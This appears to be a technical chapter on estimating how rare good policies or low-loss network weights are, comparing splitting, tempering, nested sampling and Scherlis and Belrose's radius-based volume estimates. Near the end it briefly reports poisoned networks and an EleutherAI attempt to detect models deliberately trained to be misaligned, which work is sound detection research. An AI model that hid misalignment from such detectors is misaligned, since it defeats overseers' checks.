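A simple remedy is to discard every policy on the plateau at once and record the share that actually survives. The calculation with 20 stages does this, but its standard deviation of 0.39 nats is more than twice the 0.17 nats that R/N gives for a continuous score. Another remedy builds on Cérou and Guyader's tie-breaking rule, which gives each particle a random number between 0 and 1. If the Markov chain treats this number as part of the score, the score is continuous again and the threshold can rise gradually through a plateau.

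Neither remedy helps much when there are no intermediate returns. If a maze gives one point at the exit and nothing elsewhere, and the policies are deterministic, every failed policy has the same return. Splitting has no useful threshold between failure and success, so it is no better than plain sampling. Intermediate thresholds can instead use another score, such as how close the policy gets to the exit. The product formula still holds as long as every successful policy passes all the intermediate thresholds and the last threshold is success.

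### Noisy returns

Usually one can only estimate a policy's expected return from a limited number of episodes. A run then tends to keep policies that were lucky in those episodes, so it overestimates how common good policies are.

The size of this effect follows from the volume law. When m = 1 and x is small compared with ε, V(ε + x) ≈ V(ε) e^(λx/ε). Suppose each policy's measured regret contains an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Averaging over this error multiplies the apparent volume by e^((λσ/ε)²/2), so the estimated log-rarity is too low by

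½ (λσ/ε)² nats.

For λ = 100, a tolerance of 10 points and σ = 0.2 points, the error is 2 nats, nearly four times the sampling error of 0.55 nats at R = 300. If a single episode's return has a standard deviation of 20 points, even σ = 0.2 points requires 10,000 episodes per policy.

Testing every policy on the same episodes, with the same random numbers, makes the measured return a fixed function of w. The chain can then check the threshold exactly, but the result is the log-rarity for the average return on those episodes. A policy may do better on them than on new ones.

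### Splitting on neural networks

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) is an early application of this method to neural networks. It estimates the probability that an input drawn from a chosen distribution makes a fixed, trained network violate a given property. For example, the property might be that an image classifier gives the same answer when each pixel changes slightly. The score measures how close an input comes to a violation.

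Webb and colleagues ran their main comparison on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had specified 500 properties, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated and 328 could not. They ran splitting with 10,000 particles, a passing share of 10% and 1,000 moves per particle at each threshold, and compared it with plain sampling using 10¹⁰ inputs.

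Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties and none for the other 328. Plain sampling found no violation for eight of the properties whose violations were rarest, and it took about three minutes per run, compared with about three seconds for splitting. The two methods agreed where violations were common enough for plain sampling to give reliable estimates.

In theory, letting a larger share of particles pass each threshold reduces the variance, but Webb and colleagues found that it also introduced a bias, and they chose 10% as a compromise. Larger shares require more thresholds, which probably lets more error from imperfect mixing accumulate. Estimates for CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose inputs have about four times as many dimensions as those of MNIST classifiers, needed more moves for similar accuracy, which is consistent with the calculation for the ball.

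In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked an image classifier while training it to resist small changes to its inputs. They treated any probability below e^(−250) as zero, because splitting never finishes if a violation is impossible. A search for policies needs a similar limit when the best attainable return is unknown, because there may be no policy that reaches the chosen threshold.

These results are good evidence that splitting works for moderately rare failures. However, the test of how different settings bias the estimates covers only probabilities above 10^(−6.5), which is about 15 nats. Plain sampling can't check estimates near 250 nats. The experiments also sampled inputs rather than weights, and even a small network usually has many more weights than inputs.

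*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (Zhang, Van den Broeck and Wang, 2026) applies splitting to the parameters of a model, which is a graph of causal links with a numerical weight on each. It estimates the probability, given some data, that one variable has an unusually large effect on another. The Markov chain alternates between changing the graph and changing the weights, because it can get stuck if it changes only one of them. The method also needs preliminary sampling to find suitable starting points. A policy search can skip this step when the prior is a network's initialisation distribution, which is easy to sample exactly.

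### Reading a slope from one run

A single run measures log-rarity at every threshold it passes. If the run removes one policy at a time and the jth removed policy has regret εj, then R(εj) ≈ j/N. Plotting these values against log(1/εj) gives the log-rarity curve from the first draws to the target. The slope of the curve over the strictest tolerances estimates the learning coefficient.

To measure the slope over a halving of the tolerance, count the removals J between ε and ε/2. In the power-law range with m = 1, log-rarity rises by λ log 2, so

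λ ≈ J/(N log 2).

In the ideal case, J has a Poisson distribution with mean Nλ log 2, and the variance of the estimated slope is λ/(N log 2). For λ = 100 and N = 1,000, about 69,000 removals occur during the halving, and the slope's standard deviation is √(100/693) ≈ 0.38, or 0.4% of λ. Measuring over a hundredfold fall in the tolerance reduces the standard deviation to 0.15, if the power law holds over the whole range.

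Bréhier and colleagues show that successive steps in log-rarity are independent, so the error accumulated before the tolerance reaches ε does not affect the slope. If ε and ε/2 had separate runs, their errors would not cancel, and the standard deviation of the slope would be about 1.2 if R is 300 nats at ε.

The estimated slope is for the whole parameter space, because the first particles are drawn from the full prior and can settle in any basin. If the run samples all the basins correctly, the slope equals the volume-weighted average of exponents derived earlier. With the two basins above, a run that missed the one with exponent 1 would give a slope of 3 at ε = 10⁻⁵ instead of about 1, and nothing in the curve would indicate the error.

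To estimate the LLC at a particular minimum w*, one can draw the first particles from the prior restricted to a small enough ball around w* and reject any move that leaves the ball. The slope then approaches the LLC as the tolerance falls. The run also gives the share of the ball that meets each tolerance, and multiplying this share by the ball's prior probability gives V_B(ε), including the constant c.

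## Turning tempered averages into a threshold probability

Splitting measures low-loss volume one threshold at a time. The tempered averages used to estimate the LLC provide a second way to estimate log-rarity. A series of these averages that starts at the prior determines the volume constant c, which a single average does not.

### The area under the average regret

Let G(w) be the regret of a policy, and let

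Z(b) = prior average of exp(−b G(w)).

Z(0) is 1, and Z(b) falls as b grows. Differentiating gives

−d(log Z)/db = (prior average of G e^(−bG)) / Z(b) = M(b),

where M(b) is the average regret under the tempered posterior at inverse temperature b. Integrating from 0 to b gives

−log Z(b) = ∫₀ᵇ M(t) dt.

This is *thermodynamic integration*, which Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, trace back to Kirkwood's work in 1935. Since dt = t d(log t), the same area is

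−log Z(b) = ∫ t M(t) d(log t), with t running from 0 to b.

An LLC estimator computes the integrand t M(t), which is inverse temperature times average regret. One estimate therefore gives the integrand's value at a single temperature, while log-rarity depends on the whole integral. The path must also use the original prior, not the Gaussian around w* that localises an SGLD estimate.

For example, take 200 parameters, a uniform prior on the unit ball, and a regret equal to the squared distance from the centre. Then V(ε) = ε^100 and λ = 100. At a tolerance of 0.05, the log-rarity is 100 log 20 = 299.6 nats.

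| b | Average regret M(b) | b × M(b) | −log Z(b), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.989 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.922 | 92.2 | 97.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 100.0 | 327.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 100.0 | 396.4 |

Shrinking the prior to a ball with a squared radius of 0.1 leaves the product b × M(b) at 100 when b = 2,000, but lowers the log-rarity at 0.05 to 100 log 2 = 69.3 nats. The 230-nat drop comes entirely from the early part of the path, where the average regret starts near 0.1 instead of near 1.

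In practice, one runs a Markov chain at each of several temperatures and integrates the averages with the trapezoid rule. Between b = 1,000 and b = 2,000 in the table, this gives 75.0 nats, compared with a true area of 69.3. Friel and colleagues describe a correction that uses the variance of the loss at each temperature, which can be estimated from the same chains. The corrected result is 68.8. Applying the trapezoid rule on the log b axis gives 69.3, because the integrand is flat there. The log axis cannot include b = 0, but the area below the smallest b is approximately that b times the prior's average regret.

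### A bound on the threshold probability

Z(b) averages over policies of every quality, so a further step is necessary to reach V(ε). The opposite step is easy. An identity from Birge and colleagues, applied to exp(−bG), becomes

Z(b) = ∫₀^∞ b e^(−bε) V(ε) dε,

so one splitting run gives Z at every b for which it has gone deep enough. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, writes Z in a similar way, as the Laplace transform of the prior mass at each energy. Inverting a Laplace transform numerically magnifies small errors, but there are two more direct ways to get V(ε).

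The first is a bound. If a policy's regret is at most ε, then e^(b(ε − G)) is at least 1. For any other policy it is still positive. Its prior average is therefore at least V(ε), which gives

V(ε) ≤ e^(bε) Z(b), or R(ε) ≥ −log Z(b) − bε.

The best b is the one at which M(b) = ε. For a pure power law, M(b) = λ/b, so the best b is λ/ε. Inserting Z(b) = c Γ(λ + 1) b^(−λ) from the earlier calculation gives

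bound / V(ε) = e^λ Γ(λ + 1) / λ^λ ≈ √(2πλ).

The bound therefore underestimates log-rarity by about ½ log(2πλ) nats. In the example, the best b is 2,000 and the bound is 396.4 − 100 = 296.4 nats, 3.2 nats below the true value. With λ = 500,000, the gap would be only 7.5 nats.

One can also estimate the gap and add it back, because the variance method described earlier gives λ from the samples at the final temperature.

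### An exact conversion

The second conversion needs no power law. A tempered average of any quantity f is the prior average of f e^(−bG) divided by Z(b). Let f be e^(bG) for policies with regret at most ε, and zero for all others. The exponentials cancel, which leaves

V(ε) = Z(b) × tempered average of f.

For large λ, the most efficient b is again close to λ/ε, where slightly more than half of the samples fall within the tolerance. The weights e^(bG) of those samples vary widely. For N independent samples, the relative variance of the average is about (½√(2πλ) − 1)/N. With λ = 100 and N = 1,000, the standard error is about 11%, or 0.11 nats, in addition to the error in Z(b).

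The bound needs only the average regret along the path, so noisy single-episode returns are enough if the sampler is accurate. The exact conversion needs each sampled policy's own regret, because a noisy value would enter an exponential and could put the policy on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Annealed importance sampling

*Annealed importance sampling*, which Radford Neal published in 2001, follows the path with many separate runs:

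1. Choose inverse temperatures 0 = b0 < b1 < … < bK = b.
2. Draw a policy from the prior and give it weight 1.
3. For each k from 1 to K, multiply the weight by exp(−(bk − bk−1) G), using the policy's current regret. Then move the policy with a Markov chain that preserves the tempered posterior at bk.
4. Average the final weights over all the runs.

The average weight across runs is an unbiased estimate of Z(b), even if the chains mix poorly. The logarithm of a single run's weight is −Σ (bk − bk−1) G, a noisy version of the thermodynamic integral. Multiplying each final weight by e^(bG), or by zero if the final regret exceeds ε, and then averaging gives an unbiased estimate of V(ε).

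The number of temperatures determines how much the weights vary. In the example, 100 equal steps up to b = 100 and 900 steps with equal ratios from there to b = 2,000 give the log weight a variance of about 1, if the chain mixes fully at every step. About 120 such runs, using 120,000 draws in total, would estimate V(0.05) with a relative error of 55% (roughly 0.55 nats). A perfect nested-sampling run with the same error takes about 300,000 draws.

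*Tempered sequential Monte Carlo* moves all the runs together as a population of particles and resamples them in proportion to their weights along the way. Yallup finds that, on a Gaussian test problem, the number of temperatures it needs grows only as the square root of the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, its error in log Z averaged −0.12 nats, with a spread of 0.18 nats between runs. Nested sampling overestimated log Z by 0.66 nats with only 100 dimensions, mainly because its Markov chain mixed imperfectly. Tempering therefore takes less computation than nested sampling when the average regret falls smoothly.

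### Watanabe's single-temperature shortcut

By the mean value theorem, the area under M from 0 to b equals b times the height of the curve at some intermediate point b*:

−log Z(b) = b M(b*).

Since M is decreasing, only one b* satisfies this. If we knew b*, we could run one Markov chain there instead of sampling along the whole path. For a normal distribution with unknown mean, Friel and colleagues calculate that this ideal version has lower variance than thermodynamic integration, by orders of magnitude when there are many data points. They also prove that the tempered posterior at b* is equally far from the prior and from the posterior at b in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But finding b* exactly requires already knowing log Z(b).

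Watanabe (2012) solved this for large datasets in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. For a log-likelihood loss and n observations, the relevant b is n, and b* approaches n/log n. The *widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (WBIC) is n times the average loss at that temperature. It estimates the free energy, which here is −log Z(n) plus n times the minimum loss. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by taking a localised WBIC, subtracting the loss at w*, and dividing by log n.

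Watanabe proves that the WBIC and the free energy share their two leading terms, n times the minimum loss and λ log n. The free energy also contains −(m − 1) log log n and a constant-order term that depends on the prior. The WBIC has its own constant-order term and, in some singular models, a random error that grows as √(λ log n / 2).

The constant that the shortcut drops can be larger than the log-rarity itself. With m = 1, the shortcut gives λ log b for −log Z(b), while the true value under a power law is λ log b − log c − log Γ(λ + 1). In the 200-parameter example at b = 2,000, the shortcut uses b* = 263 and gives 760 nats, but the true value is 396 nats and the correct b* is about 505. Using the shortcut in the bound would put the log-rarity at 660 nats instead of 300.

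In small statistical models, the errors are much smaller. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, compared the WBIC with exact values for two regression models of the strength of 42 pine specimens. The WBIC overestimated the log evidence (the negative of the free energy) by 2.0 and 2.4 nats. Imai identified a positive term in the WBIC that contributes to the overestimate, the *singular fluctuation*, and estimated it from the variance of each observation's log-likelihood. Subtracting this estimate cut the errors to less than 0.1 and 0.9 nats.

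Imai's correction removes a constant from the WBIC but doesn't add the constant that belongs in the free energy, which depends on the width of the prior. When Friel and colleagues raised the prior variance from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000 in the normal model with 50 observations, the WBIC increasingly overestimated the log evidence. This happened because each tenfold increase lowers the true log evidence by about ½ log 10 = 1.15 nats but hardly changes the WBIC.

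The shortcut can still be useful for comparing models whose scores are far apart. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) uses it to score causal graphs. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, the true graph beat a sparser one under every criterion, by margins of roughly 170 to 330, so an error of a few nats would not have changed the ranking. The theorem only guarantees that the leading terms of the free energy and the average at Watanabe's temperature agree, although the paper describes the two as exactly equal.

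### A set that tempering cannot find

Now suppose the regret is 0 on a set of policies with prior probability e^−100 and 1 everywhere else. For any tolerance below 1, V(ε) = e^−100 and the log-rarity is 100 nats. A small ball inside the set has the same low-loss volume at every tolerance, so the LLC there is 0. (The usual theorem makes λ positive, but it does not cover a regret that jumps or is constant around the minimum.)

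The exact path is easy to calculate, because Z(b) = e^−100 + (1 − e^−100) e^−b. To a very close approximation,

M(b) = 1/(1 + e^(b − 100)).

| b | Share of the tempered posterior in the set | Average regret | −log Z(b), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 90.0 |
| 95 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 95.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.3 |
| 105 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 100.0 |

The area under the curve is 100 nats, as expected. But no practical sampler would produce these averages. A chain that starts outside the set finds the same regret everywhere outside it, so tempering doesn't guide the chain toward the set. If the chain proposes policies from the prior, each proposal lands in the set with probability e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. A chain inside the set at b = 100 almost never leaves, because it accepts a rise of 1 in the regret with probability e^−100.

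A run that starts from the prior would therefore record an average regret of 1 at every temperature, giving −log Z = 200 nats at b = 200. A run that starts inside the set and follows the path back towards b = 0 would almost certainly record an average regret of 0 nearly all the way, giving about 0 nats. The true value is 100 nats. Running the path in both directions can reveal the problem, but not where the true value lies between the two results. Annealed importance sampling remains unbiased here only because about one run in 10^43 would reach the set and receive an enormous weight.

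Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition. *Fast Bayesian Inference for Exoplanet Discovery in Radial Velocity Data* (2015) describes the same failure when the likelihood has a broad, moderate "slab" and a narrow, high "spike". Near the critical temperature, a chain spends all its time in one or the other. *Nested sampling for materials* (2012) attributes the failure to too little overlap between distributions. Across the jump, a small change in temperature moves almost the whole distribution, so neighbouring temperatures share too few samples to measure the ratio between them.

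The bound is inaccurate across a jump even when the values of Z are exact. At ε = 0.5, the best choice of b is 100, which gives a lower bound of 49.3 nats on the log-rarity, about half the true value. The bound, maximised over b, is always a convex function of ε, so it must fall below the log-rarity curve wherever that curve is not convex. The exact conversion avoids this error. At b = 100, Z is 2e^−100 and half of the tempered posterior lies in the set, so V(0.5) = e^−100. The conversion only works if the sampler visits the set.

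### Whether nested sampling does better

Skilling (2006), in *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation*, argues that nested sampling avoids this kind of failure. It uses only the ranking of points and reduces the remaining prior volume at a steady rate, so it cannot stall at a critical temperature. An annealed population has to jump across the range where the curve bends the wrong way.

This advantage is of no practical use in the e^−100 example as it stands, because all the policies outside the set tie, as in the maze with a reward only at its exit. Random tie-breaking would be enough if exact draws were available, because half of the draws would land in the set once the remaining volume was down to 2e^−100. *Neural Transport Nested Sampling* (2026) notes that sorting continues to compress the volume even on a flat plateau, but a Markov chain still has to hit the set by chance. With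 1,000 particles, the run would pass 100,000 removals without finding the set. After 200,000 removals, it would put the log-rarity above 200 nats, the same wrong figure that tempering gives at b = 200.

A very slight slope in the regret outside the set changes the comparison. Suppose this regret is 1 − x/10,000, where x is the policy's log-rarity in nats. It falls from 1 for the most common policies to 0.99 at the edge of the set, where it drops to 0. The size of the slope doesn't matter for nested sampling. If its chain can follow the slope, 1,000 particles reach the set after about 100,000 removals, and the standard deviation of the estimated log-rarity is √(100/1,000) = 0.32 nats.

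The slope has little effect on tempering. Outside the set, x has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(1 − b/10,000), which is only 1.01 nats at b = 100. With 1,000 particles, b must reach about 9,300 before one would typically be at the edge of the set. By then, the estimate of −log Z would be about 9,300 nats instead of 100.

So nested sampling handles a jump better if ranking the worse policies leads towards the better ones. It also needs a chain that can draw from the prior above a threshold, which is the key technical requirement according to Murray, Ghahramani and colleagues in *Nested sampling for Potts models*. Skilling warns that a run can appear to have converged when it has missed a tiny region of much higher likelihood.

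Yallup's experiments support the claim under favourable conditions. One test has a Gaussian slab and a spike that is ten times narrower in every direction and holds 90% of the posterior mass. In 50 dimensions, the spike's volume is smaller than the slab's by a factor of 10^50, or 115 nats.

| Dimensions | Tempering: error in log Z | Nested sampling: error in log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.29 ± 0.00 | +0.09 ± 0.09 |
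| 50 | −2.30 ± 0.00 | +0.19 ± 0.13 |
| 200 | −2.32 ± 0.01 | too expensive to run |
| 500 | −2.32 ± 0.05 | too expensive to run |

The error of tempering is almost exactly log 10 = 2.30 nats, as expected if it found only the slab, which holds a tenth of the total. Repeated runs gave nearly the same wrong answer. If the slab held only e^−50 of the total, the same failure would produce an error of 50 nats.

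Nested sampling found the spike, but only after Yallup ran it well past the usual stopping point. The spike also lies at the centre of the slab, so the likelihood within the slab rises towards it. *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) includes a ten-dimensional test with the same arrangement, where the jump is at about 10^−12 of the prior mass. Neither test shows that nested sampling could find a spike hidden elsewhere.

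High dimensions are the other obstacle. Yallup reports that general-purpose nested sampling has had limited use beyond about 100 dimensions, because the hard threshold gives a gradient-based chain no information about which way to move. Quenched ensemble sampling replaces the threshold with a factor (ε − G)², which falls smoothly to zero at the boundary. On the slab-and-spike test, its average error stayed within about 0.2 nats up to 500 dimensions. However, the method measures the prior average of this factor, so finding V(ε) would require another conversion.

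Yallup also applied the method to classifiers with 528 to 1,280 weights on five small datasets and found no sign of a phase transition. Quenched sampling and tempering gave estimates within 0.6 nats of each other for how strongly the data supported one activation function over another. Tempering therefore seems adequate for small supervised networks, where the loss changes gradually with the weights. But a policy rewarded only at the exit of a maze is much closer to the e^−100 example.

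## Measured volumes around trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the prior probability of the region around a trained network, and their estimate includes the volume constant c. Because they start from a network that training has already found, they don't have to find the good region by sampling, as splitting and tempering do when they start from the prior.

### The neighbourhood

The trained weights w* are the *anchor*. The cost of any other weights w is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats, between the probabilities that the two networks predict. Computing it requires inputs but no correct answers.

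The neighbourhood contains all the weights reachable from w* along a straight line on which the cost never exceeds a tolerance ε. This makes it a *star domain*. If a low-cost valley bends, the neighbourhood may exclude the part beyond the bend.

The ordinary volume of a neighbourhood can be infinite. In one of the paper's handwritten-digit datasets, several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the output. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the neighbourhood's probability under the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network.

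The measured volumes differ from the LLC in that they use finite tolerances, compare different regions, and allow cost functions other than the loss. When the cost function is KL divergence from the network being measured, that network is at a minimum even halfway through training, because its divergence from itself is zero. The method therefore needs no Gaussian pull and can't produce the negative values that the standard LLC estimator gave for partly trained networks.

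### Measuring the radius in random directions

Let r(u) be the distance from the anchor to the edge of the neighbourhood in direction u. With v_d again the volume of the unit ball,

ordinary volume = v_d × average of r(u)^d over all directions.

The version with a Gaussian prior works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Find r(u) by binary search, measuring the cost at a series of trial distances.
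3. Integrate the prior density times t^(d−1) along the ray, where t is the distance from the anchor and runs from 0 to r(u).
4. Repeat for k directions, average the results, and multiply by d v_d.

This estimate of the volume is unbiased, but it is nearly always far too low. Because the radius is raised to the power d, a direction with twice the radius of another counts 2^d times as much. The average therefore depends on a few directions with very large radii, which a random sample almost never includes.

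For example, suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a half-width of 1 along half the axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 100^500 times that of the unit ball, a difference of 2,303 nats. But a random direction has about half its squared length along the short axes, so the ellipsoid's radius in that direction is only about √2. A typical sample therefore gives a volume ratio of (√2)^1000, or 347 nats, which is too low by 1,956 nats (850 orders of magnitude).

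Taking more samples hardly helps. The logarithm of a single sample has a standard deviation of about √(d/2) = 22 nats here, so averaging 100 samples raises the estimate by only about 50 nats. (An appendix to the paper gives a variance d times larger, apparently because of an algebra slip. The spread can still be much wider in real networks, where a few directions are far steeper than the rest.)

### Sampling the long directions more often

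Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by *preconditioning*. They multiply each random direction by a matrix that stretches it along axes where the cost seems flat, and correct the average for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid example, stretching the directions along the long axes by a factor of 100 relative to the short ones is equivalent to turning the neighbourhood into a sphere, so every sample gives the exact volume.

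For a quadratic cost, the ideal matrix is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian. But in a small network, the full Hessian barely improved on plain sampling. Its diagonal worked much better, as did the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. Scherlis and Belrose were surprised that the full Hessian did so poorly, and suggest that its flattest directions may not line up with the longest directions of the measured region.

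Scherlis and Belrose had no exact volumes for comparison, but they could still tell which preconditioner was best. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative unbiased estimate exceeds k times the true value with probability at most 1/k, so the probability of an overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10^−100. The estimates differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so the largest is almost certainly the closest to the true volume. This doesn't show how much volume is still missing, and they suggest thermodynamic integration as a slower way to find out.

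### Results for three networks

| Network | Parameters | Data for measuring the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | about 31 million | 10,926 tokens of text |

For the fully trained Pythia 31M and a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a number with 360 million zeros. The volume fell steeply early in training and more smoothly afterwards.

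Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" ConvNeXt, with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. It still fitted the ordinary training data but generalised worse. By the end of training, its estimated volume was smaller than the normal network's, with or without preconditioning. For much of training it had been larger. The order changed at about 30,000 steps, when the validation loss and the loss on the poisoning set also diverged strongly.

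The final difference agrees with earlier results on small networks by Huang and colleagues, who introduced the radius method. But both volumes are probably underestimates, and the error could be larger for the poisoned network if it has a wider range of curvatures, which would exaggerate the difference. Scherlis and Belrose worry that a sophisticated preconditioner could favour one anchor over another, so they also report the plain estimates.

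### How much of the total comes from the constant

Most of the log-rarity measured for Pythia comes from the constant c, which the LLC leaves out. When m = 1, log-rarity is λ log(1/ε) − log c, and λ is at most d/2, or 15.5 million. At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, log10(1/ε) is 2, so the λ term accounts for at most 31 million of the 360 million digits. The constant accounts for at least 329 million, or 91%.

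This split depends on the unit used to measure the tolerance. In units of 0.01 nats, the tolerance is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the constant accounts for the whole total. In units of 10^21 nats, the constant would account for almost none of it. Tightening the tolerance by a given factor has the same effect in any unit. With a slope of d/2, making the tolerance 100 times smaller adds 31 million digits, and doubling the total would require making it about 10^23 times smaller.

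The earlier example of a sum of squares with a centred Gaussian prior helps explain why the constant is so large. With 31 million parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, its formula gives 140 million digits, of which 109 million come from the constant, mainly because all the parameters have to share one small tolerance. The other 220 million digits in the Pythia estimate could come from steeper curvature, from weights far from the centre of the prior, or from an underestimate of the volume.

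A rough check suggests that steep curvature alone does not explain the estimate, which is 26.7 nats, or 38.6 bits, per parameter. Suppose each weight can vary within a band one millionth of the prior's standard deviation wide while the total loss stays below 0.01 nats. The prior probability of this box is a lower bound on the volume. Its negative log is 14.7 nats per weight, plus half the squared distance from the prior's centre in standard deviations. To reach 26.7 nats, the root-mean-square distance would have to be about 4.9 standard deviations. So if changes this small are harmless, either training moved the weights very far from the centre or the estimated volume is much too low.

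### A slope of d/2

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the tolerance. For Pythia, the estimated volume roughly followed a power law in the tolerance with an exponent of d/2, as it would for a quadratic cost. ConvNeXt gave a similar result between 10^−5 and 10^−2 nats. Published LLC estimates are lower than d/2. The paper suggests that the difference may arise because KL divergence from the anchor is less degenerate than the training loss, or because the Gaussian prior limits how far flat directions extend.

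Neither explanation seems sufficient. A smooth prior that is positive at the anchor doesn't change the exponent, and a completely flat direction adds nothing to it under any prior. The choice of cost can change the exponent, but for ConvNeXt the KL cost must also be highly degenerate. The network assigns probabilities to ten classes for each of 1,024 images, giving 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 free numbers. At the anchor, the cost can therefore curve in at most 9,216 of the 3.4 million directions. In the remaining directions, it grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance, so each adds at most 1/4 to the exponent. The neighbourhood's volume exponent is then at most about 850,000, half the measured slope of 1.7 million.

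The radius method itself is a better explanation. Almost every random direction has a component along a curved axis, so the loss rises in proportion to r² at small distances. The radius then scales as √ε, and r^d as ε^(d/2), whatever the true exponent. For the loss w1² in the plane, a fixed set of random directions gives a slope of 1, while the true λ is 1/2. Directions almost parallel to the flat axis would correct the slope, but they become rarer as ε shrinks. A fixed preconditioner doesn't prevent this at small tolerances.

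The slope of d/2 is therefore weak evidence about the LLC. Published LLC estimates may also be inaccurate, and Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that estimated values likely differ from the true ones.

### Later tests

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the poisoning test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a version of Huang's method that measures ordinary volume. Poisoned networks again had smaller volumes, except in a few CIFAR-10 cases with very little poisoned data. But networks trained on larger sets of correctly labelled data also had smaller volumes, and they generalised better.

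Fan and colleagues compared a network trained on 60 MNIST images with one trained on 60,000, measuring both volumes with the loss on the 60 images. The network trained on 60,000 images had the smaller volume but a test accuracy of about 98%, compared with 68% for the other. A small volume can therefore accompany either good or bad generalisation. They also found that volumes shrank during *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

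In two other tasks, training sometimes found networks with smaller volumes than networks trained on larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions may together hold more volume than a few large ones. Log-rarity would include the combined volume of all these regions, which a measurement around one anchor can't capture.

Scherlis and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, tested whether local volume predicts how networks learn. In randomly initialised networks, larger weights and extra layers did not reduce the volume, although earlier work had associated both with more complex functions. Volumes generally fell during training on modular addition, but networks with similar volumes learned differently. Those with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, grokked more often than those with ReLU.

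In another post, EleutherAI used local volume to look for anomalous inputs to a model. Each method was scored by the probability that it ranked an anomalous input above a normal one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Treating inputs with small volumes as anomalous scored 0.38, while the best method based on the network's internal activations scored 0.76. Local volume also did poorly at detecting models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and the group has no current plans to continue this research. These results are evidence against local volume as a predictor or detector, but they don't test whether the volume estimates are accurate.

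### From a neighbourhood to log-rarity

A policy's neighbourhood contains policies that behave like it, while log-rarity counts every policy that performs at least as well. In the problem with 20 states and four actions, a policy with 15 right actions has a log-rarity of 18 bits. Only one of the 4^20 deterministic policies behaves exactly like it, so its behavioural neighbourhood has a probability of 2^−40, or 40 bits. The worst policy also gets 40 bits, so the size of this neighbourhood does not measure how good a policy is.

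The neighbourhood can still provide an upper bound on log-rarity if similar behaviour guarantees a similar return. Suppose an episode has T actions and the cost is the average KL divergence per action over the states the anchor visits. The divergence between whole episodes is then at most Tε. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any event's probability to √(Tε/2), so the expected return falls by at most that fraction of its possible range.

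With 100 actions, returns between 0 and 100 points and a tolerance of 10^−6 nats, every policy in the neighbourhood has a regret at most 0.7 points above the anchor's. The negative logarithm of the neighbourhood's probability is therefore an upper bound on log-rarity at a regret threshold 0.7 points above the anchor's regret. Underestimating the neighbourhood's volume loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

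At 0.01 nats, the tolerance used for Pythia, the guaranteed limit on the loss would be 71 points, which is too weak to be useful. But very small tolerances require more numerical precision. At 10^−6 nats, rounding errors made the binary search fail for the poisoned ConvNeXt.
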